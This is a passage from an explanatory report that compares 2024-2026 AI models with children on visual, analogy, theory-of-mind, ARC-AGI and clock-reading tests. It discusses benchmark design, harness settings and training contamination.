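These models could write and run Python programs, which the January models couldn't. A program can enlarge a corner of the picture, count the pixels of one colour or search a maze for the way out. On four other picture tests in Kimi's table, using Python raised scores by about 2 to 23 points. Subtracting 23 points from Claude Fable 5's score would still leave it well above January's best, so the models themselves have probably improved a lot too, unless Python helps much more on BabyVision than on those four tests.

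People also trace mazes with a finger or a pencil, as Chen's team points out, and children aren't marked down for it, so letting a model use Python seems fair, though some readers will feel it is cheating. A late-2026 model with its usual tools seems to come close to an adult on this test, and "worse than a three-year-old" no longer seems to describe the best systems. We can't say which age group they now match, because the children took only the short version.

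### Bad eyesight or bad reasoning?

BabyVision tests little of what we have called flexible understanding. Somebody who needs glasses may miscount a stack of blocks and still work out the rules of an unfamiliar card game, so we need to know how much of the gap comes from seeing rather than thinking.

In *Evaluating Large Vision-and-Language Models on Children's Mathematical Olympiads*, Cherian, Peng and colleagues (2024) built a test set called SMART-840 from five years of Math Kangaroo, a competition for American grades 1 to 12 (roughly ages 6 to 18). About 30,000 children took the competition each year. They averaged 64.2%, while GPT-4o scored about 42%.

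A problem's difficulty for children was a poor predictor of its difficulty for the models. The team correlated the share of children who solved each problem with whether GPT-4o solved it. The correlations for different grades ranged from −0.09 to 0.26, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean no relation. GPT-4o also did better on the problems for the oldest pupils than on those for the youngest, which the team took as a sign that models lack the foundations on which children build.

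The paper's own figures suggest a duller explanation for that last result.

| GPT-4o on SMART-840 | Grades 1–2 | Grades 11–12 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of problems with pictures | 89.2% | 48.7% |
| Accuracy on problems with pictures | 36.5% | 32.9% |
| Accuracy on text-only problems | 92.3% | 66.2% |
| Accuracy on all problems | 42.5% | 50.0% |

GPT-4o did better on younger children's problems than on older children's, both among problems with pictures and among those without. Its overall score was lower for the youngest only because nearly nine in ten of their problems had pictures, which it handled poorly.

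Cherian's team also tested an early version of o1, which couldn't process images, on the text-only problems. It scored between 84.6% and 100% depending on the grade, while the children scored between 64% and 71%. It solved 22 of 26 problems for grades 5 and 6, and 49 of 53 for grades 7 and 8. Twelve-year-olds fall in the middle of those grades, so on written puzzles of this kind, a reasoning model was ahead of even those who enter maths competitions in 2024. The question papers were public, so o1 may have trained on some of them, but that would have helped GPT-4o too, which scored only 58% on the same 26 problems for grades 5 and 6.

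AI models still have trouble with pictures. *ARCANA* (2026), a set of analogy puzzles published in October, presents each problem either in words alone or in words with images. Most models did worse with the images, except on a few kinds of puzzle, such as those about pendulums, where the images helped. Extra information shouldn't hurt a model that sees and reasons well, so the problem is probably how these models handle images. Tan's team notes that specialised vision networks can do mental rotation very well, so whatever stopped the 22 models isn't a limit on neural networks in general.

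### Carrying a rule to an unfamiliar alphabet

Models have also done worse than children on puzzles made only of symbols, so poor visual perception can't explain all their failures. In *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024), University of Amsterdam psychologist Claire Stevenson, Melanie Mitchell and others gave letter puzzles to children aged seven to nine, adults and language models. For example, if "a b" becomes "a c", then "j k" becomes "j l", because the last letter moves on by one.

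The team then set the same puzzles in the Greek alphabet, and finally in a made-up alphabet of symbols whose order was given. The children and adults easily applied the rule to the new alphabets. The models did well with ordinary letters but got worse as the alphabet became less familiar. This result bears closely on the claim that AI understanding is shallow, because only the alphabet changes and the rule stays the same.

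Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu, who had earlier found strong analogical reasoning in GPT-3, explained failures like this differently. Moving one step along an unfamiliar alphabet requires keeping track of positions in a list, and language models were bad at counting positions. When the researchers let GPT-4 write and run code on puzzles with scrambled alphabets, it did about as well as people. They concluded that the model could work out the analogy but had trouble tracking the positions. Stevenson's children managed without code, but a seven-year-old who has just learned the alphabet has also had a lot of practice at working out which letter comes next.

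Two related studies used pictures, so differences in visual perception make both harder to interpret. KidsARC is a child-friendly set of the grid puzzles in ARC-AGI. *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (Joffe and Eliasmith, 2025) describes it as 17 puzzles with one worked example each. Stevenson's group gave it to children, adults and models, and both children and adults beat most of the models. Young children and models both sometimes copied part of the puzzle as their answer. In their other errors, people tended to understand the idea but apply it wrongly, while models more often combined the given grids.

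KiVA, by Eunice Yiu, Alison Gopnik and colleagues, compared models with children aged three to five. A child sees an everyday object change, for example by turning on its side, then says what changed, says how, and picks the picture in which a new object has changed in the same way. The models, including o1, could usually say what had changed, but they had much more trouble with the other two steps, especially when the change was in number or orientation. The children did far better at all three steps.

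All three studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. Analogies can still be hard for models, though. In October 2026, *ARCANA* found that even its strongest models solved only some of its puzzles, and that models were more likely to get the answer when they had produced a correct analogy along the way. It has no scores from children, and at least one of the models it tested, GPT 5.2, was already old by then.

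### Gopnik's four-year-olds

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, has the best-developed theory of why children should outperform AI models. She distinguishes between passing on what people already know and discovering what nobody has told you. She thinks language models are superb at the first, and compares them with writing, printing and libraries, which also let people draw on what others have learned. Children do both, constantly imitating adults but also experimenting to see what happens. Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes her as saying that a truly intelligent computer should "learn about the world like a human child".

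With Yiu and Eliza Kosoy, she tested the distinction by asking about tools. For example, someone who has to draw a circle without a compass could choose a ruler, which belongs with compasses in a pencil case, or a teapot, which has a round base to draw around. Children aged three to seven picked the useful object about 85% of the time, adults about 96%, and GPT-4 about 76%. Weaker models did much worse, although most were good at saying which objects normally go together.

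GPT-4 scored nine points below a group of children with an average age under six, which isn't a large gap for a model from 2023. The formats also differed, since the children watched an animation and the models read a description. The result supports Gopnik's distinction better for the older models than for GPT-4.

Her other well-known experiment uses machines that light up when certain blocks are on top of them. Some need one block of the right kind, while others need two together. Four-year-olds experimented with the machines on a screen and worked out the rule after a few tries. GPT-3 and other models of the time were given a script of what the children had seen, and GPT-3 failed badly.

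More recent models do better at this. In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (2025), Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues let models experiment with such machines in text. The models readily learned when any one special block was enough to activate the machine, but struggled when it needed two at once, even if the evidence was just as good.

Adults make the same mistake, and small children make it much less. A 2017 study in Gopnik's publication list, *Alison Gopnik Theory and Review Papers*, examined how flexibility changes with age by showing people evidence for an unusual rule about how a machine worked. Preschoolers were the most willing to accept the rule, followed by schoolchildren, then adolescents and adults. On this task, then, both adults and models that reason like them are less flexible than a four-year-old. The model's mistake also fits Gopnik's theory, since a model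 trained on adults' writing would be expected to pick up their assumptions. But GX-Chen's team greatly reduced the problem by having the model list the possible rules and cross off those that the evidence contradicted. A company could easily train a model to follow this procedure.

Gopnik restated her position in July 2026. The Humanist Review's *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (2026) explains it through a legend, a folk tale and the idea of a digital child. The legend is about the golem, a clay creature in Jewish tradition that comes to life and gets out of control. The John Templeton Foundation quotes her as saying that most talk of superintelligence follows this plot, and that it is "not the correct story" about current systems.

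In the folk tale that Gopnik prefers, travellers promise villagers a soup made from only a stone. They say it would be even better with a carrot, and then with an onion, until the villagers have supplied a whole dinner. In her version, the stone is the learning algorithm. The public supplies the text, hired workers rank the answers and users write careful prompts, but everybody credits the algorithm with the result.

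The story is a good corrective to the idea that the algorithm does everything, but it describes ChatGPT in 2022 better than the models of 2026. Training like o1's also uses the model's own successful attempts, which don't correspond to anything the villagers contribute. Nor does the story easily account for AI's part in the recent progress on the Navier–Stokes problem. Gopnik could fairly reply that checking a proof needs no contact with the physical world, and that children find things out mostly by touching, dropping and trying.

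In 1950, Alan Turing suggested building a child's mind and then educating it, instead of trying to build an adult mind. A column by the president of the Association for Psychological Science contrasts a creative four-year-old with predictable AI. According to Gopnik, AI companies have so far built something closer to a library than to a child who uses one.

### Sally's marble

The gap has largely closed on one classic test. Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The test asks where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. Three-year-olds usually say the box, because that's where the marble is. Most children correctly say the basket from the age of four or five, once they understand that someone can believe something that isn't true.

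Early language models often got the standard story right, but this was weak evidence of understanding because the story is all over the internet. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman made small changes to it, such as letting the character see into the container. GPT-3.5 kept giving the original answer, even though the changes had made it wrong.

Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, then wrote 40 new tasks that were harder to pass by luck or habit. Each had a false-belief story, three versions in which the character knew the truth, and copies of all four with the locations swapped. A model passed a task only if it got all eight right. Guessing between two containers would give it at most a 1 in 256 chance of doing so. GPT-4 passed 75% of the tasks, about the level of six-year-olds in earlier studies.

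Max van Duijn and colleagues at Leiden University gave 11 models and children aged seven to ten rewritten versions of standard tests, covering not only false beliefs but also topics such as irony and beliefs about other people's beliefs. They found in 2023 that the best GPT models often beat the children. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), Ian de Haan, Peter van der Putten and van Duijn found that reasoning models cope much better with rewording and with altered stories like Ullman's. They attributed this to the models finding the right answer more reliably, rather than to a new way of thinking about minds.

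For this report, how reliably models perform matters more than how they do it. Keeping up with a changed story is one of the three abilities that make up flexible understanding, and reasoning models now do it well here. Results from the stories in LEVANTE-bench are consistent with this. Children found some kinds of question about the stories harder than others, whereas models scored about the same on questions about facts, feelings and false beliefs.

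A written story includes everything that matters, usually in three or four sentences. A child at a birthday party has to notice unprompted that a friend hasn't heard about the surprise. Passing the Sally test doesn't show that a model or a five-year-old would notice this, but we have other evidence about five-year-olds.

### Which of these children are twelve?

Very few of these tests report results for twelve-year-olds specifically. BabyVision had 20 twelve-year-olds, each answering 20 questions. LEVANTE-bench includes children up to age 12, but groups them by ability rather than age. The Math Kangaroo figures for grades 5 to 8 are the best evidence about that age, though they come from children who chose to enter a maths competition. The letter puzzles used children aged seven to nine, and KiVA and Gopnik's experiments used even younger children.

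When a model fails a test that a four-year-old passes, we can safely conclude that a twelve-year-old would also do better than the model if the ability improves with age, as following a tangled line does. The light-up machines don't support that conclusion, because older children do worse on them than younger ones.

An older child is not necessarily harder for AI to match than a younger one. Much of what a child gains between six and twelve comes from school, such as fluent reading, fractions and a much larger vocabulary, and models are very good at all of these. Their worst results have come from abilities that children mostly have before they start school, like telling where a line goes or turning a shape around in the mind. On a test that mixed all these skills, a model might well beat the average twelve-year-old and still fail the items that a toddler finds easy.

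### Is a child a fair yardstick?

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel think this style of comparison rests on a mistake. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), they argue against ranking minds on a single line from insects through mice, children and adults to superintelligence. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and think no single number can capture it without arbitrary choices. In their terms, people have "familiar intelligence", with strengths and weaknesses in patterns we are used to, while AI is likely to have "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman insight with blunders that hardly any person would make.

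It follows that a silly mistake doesn't, by itself, show that a system lacks general intelligence, and that a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that it has it. A defender of AI could misuse this point to dismiss every failure as merely strange, but a system that fails at enough things can't achieve many kinds of goals, so by definition it lacks general intelligence. We should ask what each failure prevents the system from doing. A model that can't mentally rotate shapes will be little help with assembling flat-pack furniture but may still be a good accountant.

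In LEVANTE-bench, the tasks that were hard for children tended to be hard for models too, and the match was closer for larger and better models. It was still clearly worse than the match between two random halves of the children. So models seem to be getting somewhat more like children as they improve, at least on these six tasks.

A short test still reveals much less about an AI model than about a child, because the model's abilities are so uneven. In her August 2026 interview with Quanta Magazine, Mitchell called for better ways to measure machine cognition. Psychologists who study babies have the most relevant experience, since babies can't explain their answers either.

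A child who fails to show an ability may still have it. Jean Piaget noticed that babies younger than about eight months don't search for a toy when somebody hides it under a cloth, and he concluded that they didn't know it still existed. In the 1980s, Renée Baillargeon and colleagues instead measured how long babies looked at events. Even at three or four months, babies looked longer when a solid object seemed to pass through a hidden one, which suggests that they knew the hidden object was there. Piaget's babies may have known where the toy was but been unable to organise a search.

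The wording of instructions also affects models' scores. When Tan's team told a small model, Qwen 0.8B, to reason step by step, its maths score rose from about 30% to 57%, but its vocabulary score fell from 72% to 48%. Someone who tried only one wording could have drawn the wrong conclusion from either task.

But some failures persisted despite every remedy researchers tried, and these deserve more weight. The models Tan's team tested did not score reliably above chance on mental rotation with any wording the team tried, and neither did models with extra training in spatial reasoning. In case models could see the route through a maze but not put it into words, Chen's team asked three image generators to draw their answers to BabyVision questions. The best generator got 18.3% of the questions right, and none solved a maze. These were different systems from the ones that had answered in words,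 so the test wasn't perfect, but it gave no sign of a hidden ability.

A model may also pass a test because it has already seen the answers, a problem that hardly arises with babies. The LEVANTE questions are openly available online, and Chen's team found many of its pictures by searching the web. A good result on either test would be more convincing if it held up on newly drawn pictures.

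## Puzzles whose rules must be worked out on the spot

Inventing a new rule for every question and keeping the questions secret can stop a model from recalling an answer. François Chollet has tested machines this way since 2019 with ARC-AGI. For years his puzzles were among the best evidence that AI couldn't work out a new rule from a few examples. In 2026 the leading models caught up with people on them, and most of the debate is now about how they did it.

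### Intelligence as quick learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet separated intelligence from skill, because a programmer can give a machine almost any skill by supplying enough knowledge or practice. A chess program that has played itself millions of times may beat every person alive, but that is little evidence of how it would do at an unfamiliar game. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. If two learners reach the same standard at a new task, the one that needed less experience and less built-in knowledge is more intelligent by this measure.

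ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, similarly defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This efficiency is hard to measure because nobody can look up how much relevant practice a learner has already had. Chollet therefore tried to make puzzles where knowing a lot of chemistry, for example, wouldn't help. They are meant to need only core knowledge, the basic grasp of objects, shapes and simple physics that people have from early childhood.

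Each puzzle in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the left grid of each pair into the right one, then apply it to a new grid. In a very small puzzle of this kind, with letters for colours and dots for empty squares, the pairs might look like this:

```
First pair       R R . B       R R . R
                 R . . .  -->  R . . .
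                 . . . .       . . . .

Second pair      R . . .       B . . .
                 . . B B  -->  . . B B
                 . . B B       . . B B

Question         G G . .
                 . . . Y  -->  ?
                 . Y Y Y
```

In the first pair, the blue square turns red. This could mean that blue always turns red, or that the shape on the right copies the colour of the shape on the left. The second pair rules out both ideas, because there a red square on the left turns blue. Perhaps only single squares change colour, but the last grid has none, so nothing in it would change. The likeliest rule is that the smaller shape takes the colour of the larger one. The two green squares therefore turn yellow, and the top row of the answer is Y Y followed by two dots. Most people would find this rule quickly, probably without noticing that they had rejected three others.

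Real puzzles use up to ten colours and grids of up to 30 by 30 squares. People take about 30 seconds on average for a puzzle from the first version, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the original private set scored 97% and 98%. The best program in a 2020 contest scored about 20% by trying huge numbers of combinations of ready-made operations. Making language models bigger barely raised their scores until companies trained them to reason.

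ARC Prize (2025) released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, that March. The format is the same, but a puzzle may combine several rules, and people take about five minutes on average. At least two people had solved each puzzle, while language models without reasoning training scored 0%. OpenAI's o3, which had just done very well on the first version, scored 3% that May. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treated this as evidence that AGI was not close. It recommended following scores on ARC-AGI-2, and later ARC-AGI-3, as the best measure of progress its author knew.

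Scores rose quickly. By December 2025, ARC Prize had measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 90.4% for that model in July 2026, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8% in November.

### Did the models practise?

ARC Prize's own *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that this rise happened because the leading models trained on many similar puzzles, whether or not their developers intended it. A company would have a model invent and solve new puzzles of the same kind, then check the solutions automatically, train the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones, and repeat the process until it had covered millions of puzzles.

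The paper's evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize presents its grids to models as numbers, and its instructions in this test mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. Yet in its working, the model matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as ARC-AGI does. It could hardly have guessed this colour code, so its training data clearly included ARC-AGI material. But people have discussed the public puzzles online since 2019, and a model could learn the code from those discussions without practising on millions of puzzles.

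The usual defence, keeping the scoring puzzles hidden, prevents models from memorising the answers. Models can still practise on other puzzles, and after enough practice, any hidden puzzle will probably resemble one they have already solved. By Chollet's definition, a high score after that much practice is weak evidence of intelligence.

Results from ARC Prize's annual contest help show whether high scores come from leaked answers or from practice. Contestants' programs run offline on a fully private set of puzzles. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 was 24% in 2025. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% in December 2026 and that three other teams also passed 85%. Leaked answers are a poor explanation for these scores because contestants never saw the puzzles. But these teams built their systems for this one test, so the results also show how much deliberate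 preparation can raise scores.

One entry, a model with only 76 million weights trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard. GPT-3 was more than two thousand times larger. The small model had almost no knowledge of the world, so its score suggests that ARC-AGI-2 tests something narrower than flexible understanding.

A more direct sign of this is that in July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which is meant to test the same general ability in a different format.

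### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the pairs of grids with 135 small computer games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the shapes are or how to win. Apart from how to reply, ARC Prize told the models only "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win".

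The games are turn-based, so fast reactions don't help, and they contain no letters, numbers or pictures of familiar things such as flowers. One is a maze with guards and moving patrols, but nothing labels them as guards. The first level of each game is easy and teaches the basic controls. Later levels combine what the player has learned. Most games take people a few minutes.

ARC Prize scores a model by how many moves it needs compared with people. The score for each level is (h/a)², where a is the number of moves the model took to finish it and h is the number taken by roughly the median person among those who finished it. A model that takes 20 moves where the person took 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the total and the last for 5/15, so a model that matches people on the first three levels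 and then gets stuck scores 40%.

Thinking doesn't count as a move, so the score measures how much experience of the game a player needed. This fits Chollet's definition well, and it penalises programs that try everything. The winning program in a small trial contest in 2025 mostly looked for moves that changed the screen and relied on chance to reach a solution.

At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. ARC Prize contrasted this with its claim that people could solve 100% of the games. The 100% means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, not that all ten did, and ARC Prize kept only games that met this standard. In *momom2's Shortform*, momom2 called the comparison "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize had chosen its measure to produce a striking result. The baseline leaves out everyone who failed to finish the level, and squaring the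 ratio further lowers the score of anyone a little slower than the baseline.

The complaint is fair, but the gap remains. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average tester would have scored 48%. A better comparison in March was therefore roughly 48% for an ordinary person against less than 1% for the best model. The testers came from a range of professions, so the baseline describes working adults, and a twelve-year-old might do better or worse.

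### What the model is allowed to remember

Part of the gap came from the harness, the software through which the models played. ARC Prize used the same plain harness for every company's models, and it discarded a model's private reasoning after each move. The model could still see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out its plan again on every turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

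In July 2026 OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games with two settings it uses in ChatGPT. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other summarises a long history instead of cutting off the beginning. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without any company's special settings keeps the comparison fair.

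Since September, ARC Prize has published both kinds of result. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes a "Standard" harness, which carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep, and a "Provider Adapter", which also preserves its reasoning and summarises long histories. The difference can be large:

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard | ARC-AGI-3, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
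| o3 | May 2025 | 3% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 37.6% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | – | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

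(ARC Prize lists Fable 5.2's 97.7% without naming the harness, but it is almost certainly an adapted score, since Faisal gives 81.2% as the standard one.)

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that many news reports, including TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models used different harnesses. It also points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning setting was "none", 34 points more than it scored on the standard harness at full effort.

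The objection to the comparison is right, but the headline exaggerates. The adapter lets the model keep its own thoughts, which people do without special software, and contains no rules, hints or strategies for the games. GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same help in OpenAI's July test and scored only 38.3%, on games that ARC Prize designed to be easier than the hidden ones. Even on the standard harness, the best score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in less than two months, so the models themselves must have improved a great deal.

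The adapted score seems more relevant to the comparison with a child, because the standard test makes models forget their plan after every move, and we don't test children that way. The standard score therefore partly measures note-taking. That is useful to know, and the best model still loses nearly a fifth of the marks on the standard test, but poor note-taking isn't the same as failing to work out a rule.

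A harness would weaken the result if people had written solutions into it. Researchers at Duke University studied three of the public games and built a harness that used their own strategy. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the model scored 0% on another game with or without the harness. There is much less reason to suspect that the adapter contains solutions, because it works by preserving a conversation, and Astra used it to solve nearly every hidden game.

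### Fewer moves and a bigger bill

ARC Prize found in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that once a leading model has worked out how a game behaves, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. With the adapter, Astra at full effort used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more moves than people even when they won.

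People are still much cheaper. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its testers $115 for a 90-minute session in which they tried about nine games, plus $5 for each one they finished. That comes to less than $18 for a finished game, so the model cost roughly twenty times as much. (ARC Prize also priced the electricity equivalent of a tester's brain, at less than a tenth of a cent a game, but nobody can hire a brain at that rate.)

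The extra cost may not last. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest system that runs a freely available model on a single graphics card with no internet connection. Given nine hours, it scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. The system tests its guesses about a game with short runs of moves and keeps files of those it has confirmed and those it has ruled out. What it learns about a test game does not change the model's weights.

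The official score doesn't count the thinking that goes into each move. A model can consider many possibilities before it presses a key, while a person will probably just press one and see what happens. Astra's low move count shows that it needs little experience of a new game, which is what the claim about children is mostly about, but it doesn't show that the games are easy for Astra.

### Were the games really new?

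The objection about practice applies to ARC-AGI-3 too, but less strongly. ARC Prize deliberately made the hidden games different from the public ones and checked new games for overlap. Two games were probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs would be. The two sets do seem to differ, since ARC Prize notes that one contest prizewinner reported that results on the public games were an unreliable guide to leaderboard scores. ARC Prize has also guarded the hidden games fairly carefully. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize at first declined to test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's data-retention rules would have exposed the hidden questions.

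A company could still build thousands of small games that come without instructions and train its models on them. ARC Prize regards this as getting around the test's purpose, but outsiders can't check whether anyone has done it. Five AI companies sponsor the test, although ARC Prize has appointed an academic panel to audit its procedures.

Claude Opus 5 took the lead on ARC-AGI-3 in July. ARC Prize credited stronger logical reasoning, which it said helped the model explore and plan in unfamiliar games, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The score alone is not enough to confirm that explanation, because practice on similar games could also raise scores.

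The way Astra played is better evidence than its score. Its notes recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make in what order, in a compact algebraic shorthand it made up as it went along. In a separate test where it could also write code, it tackled the maze with guards by first building a program to find routes, then adding rules for fighting, a model of how the patrols moved, and finally a program that checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. A system that only matched the game to a memorised one would have little use for any of this. However, ARC Prize picked these examples to publish, so we don't know how typical they are.

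Astra's results also cast doubt on an explanation that ARC Prize itself gave in March. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper said that reasoning models work well only where their training covers the field and a computer can check the answers, whereas human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge in this way. A computer can check whether somebody has won a game, but the designers made these games so that knowledge of a field wouldn't help. A score near 100% is therefore hard to explain on this view, unless companies had made such games another field that their models know well.

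### From finding rules to inventing ideas

The first of our three tests was working out a new rule from a few examples, like the child who picks up the cousins' card game by watching. An ARC-AGI-3 game matches this fairly closely, because the player gets no explanation and has to drop any guess that the next move shows to be wrong. The best models of late 2026 do this in fewer moves than a typical adult who succeeds. It is no longer true that AI systems need thousands of examples of an unfamiliar rule to learn it.

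It is less certain that the models are intelligent in Chollet's sense, because his definition also counts how much practice they had beforehand, and companies don't publish that. A child picks up the card game without having trained on a million others. If the models needed that kind of training, they have a good general skill at small games but may need as much training again to learn the next skill.

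Results from cheaper models give some reason to take this possibility seriously. ARC Prize lists Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, at 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2's grid puzzles but 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3's games. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% and 2.8%. Both models had become good at the puzzles without becoming good at the games, which are made from the same few basic ideas. Some of this gap may be due to the harness, as it was with GPT-5.6 Sol. But most twelve-year-olds who could solve four in five of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles would presumably get further with the games.

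The games are also much tidier than ordinary life. The same move in the same situation always has the same result, and there is a definite way to win. ARC Prize says that the test doesn't capture the complexity or open-endedness of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. A child who starts at a new school has to work out unwritten rules that differ from one teacher to the next, without the clear signal of progress that a game gives when a player completes a level.

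ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will target the "invention gap", meaning tasks that need a new idea. That would come closer to testing Benson-Tilsen's complaint that models get their concepts from people, because in all three ARC-AGI tests so far, the model only had to find a rule that somebody else had invented.

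## Simple tasks on which strong systems have failed

A model that does well at an unfamiliar game may still fail our second test, noticing when a familiar problem has changed. Some of the best-known AI failures are of this kind. Others come from tasks that look too basic for a strong system to get wrong, like reading a clock. Most of these examples date from 2022 to 2025, and some describe current systems much better than others.

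### The surgeon's son

In an old riddle, a father and son have a traffic accident. The father dies and the boy goes to hospital, where the surgeon sees him and cries out "it is my son!" How could this be true? The usual answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, and people who picture surgeons as men tend to miss it. This wording of the riddle comes from *Decoding Stumpers* (2023), which compared people and language models on trick questions.

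Suppose the mother dies instead, and the story mentions that the surgeon is the boy's father. There is no trick left, and a child who was listening could easily say who the surgeon is. But Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *The Shallowness of Current AIs* that the models of 2025 often gave the trick answer to altered versions like this.

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) measured the same weakness with 30 other riddles. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse's name is Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models answered both versions of every riddle ten times each, and 100 adults answered six questions each. The models averaged 84.9% on the genuine riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones, while the adults did better on the altered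 ones.

| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles | Riddles recited almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 30.1% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 91.1% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.1% | 43.5% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 61.6% | 10% |
| Adults | 50.5% | 80.5% | – |

The last column comes from a memorization test in which the team gave each model the first 40% of a genuine riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the genuine version and the less likely it was to solve the altered one. This is good evidence that memorization interfered with solving the altered riddles. But Gemini 3.1 Pro could recite as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and was rarely fooled, so a model can memorize a riddle and still detect a change to it.

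A question that ends "How is this possible?" usually has a trick, so it was perhaps reasonable for the models to assume one. Fascendini's team replies that the models still failed to check whether this particular question needed a trick answer. That seems right, because the team also gave credit for trick answers that fitted the altered story.

A better defence is that the models had to answer straight away. According to the paper, none of them used a reasoning mode, while the adults had as long as they liked. Reasoning models do much better on the altered versions of the Sally story discussed earlier, and they may well do better here too.

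Children also have to learn to tell trick questions from straightforward ones, and those aged three to seven did so gradually in a 2025 study by Junyi Chu and colleagues, which Fascendini's team cites. A twelve-year-old should therefore find most of the altered riddles easy.

This study didn't include the surgeon riddle, and newer models have since replaced the leading ones it tested, so we can't say how often the best systems of late 2026 still get the riddle wrong. Kelly's results with altered elementary questions suggest that such mistakes are now rare on a single try but still happen.

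### Telling the time

Clock reading has been harder to fix. In early 2025, researchers at the University of Edinburgh showed seven models 62 pictures of clock faces. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, puts the best result at 22.6%, by Gemini 2.0. The models did better with pictures of calendars, where o1 answered 80% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o 43%. They made more mistakes on questions that needed counting than on questions about well-known holidays. This is what we'd expect from a system that relies on memory, since the date of Christmas appears in many documents but the weekday a hundred days later usually has to be worked out.

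Alek Safar launched a harder test, ClockBench, in September 2025. It has 180 clock faces and 720 questions. A model has to read the time and any date or weekday shown, or identify the time as impossible. It then has to add or subtract some time, turn a hand by a given angle, and convert the time to another time zone.

The top score at launch was 13.3%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. By March 2026, GPT-5.4 had reached 50.6%, according to Stanford HAI. In September, *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) gave the top score as 66.7%, by GPT-5.6 Sol. Humans score about 90%, although the original human score came from only five people. The best model had closed about two-thirds of the gap in a year, and stronger models have come out since.

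Not every leading model had improved. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on the Arena, where people vote between pairs of answers, but it scored 8.9% on ClockBench.

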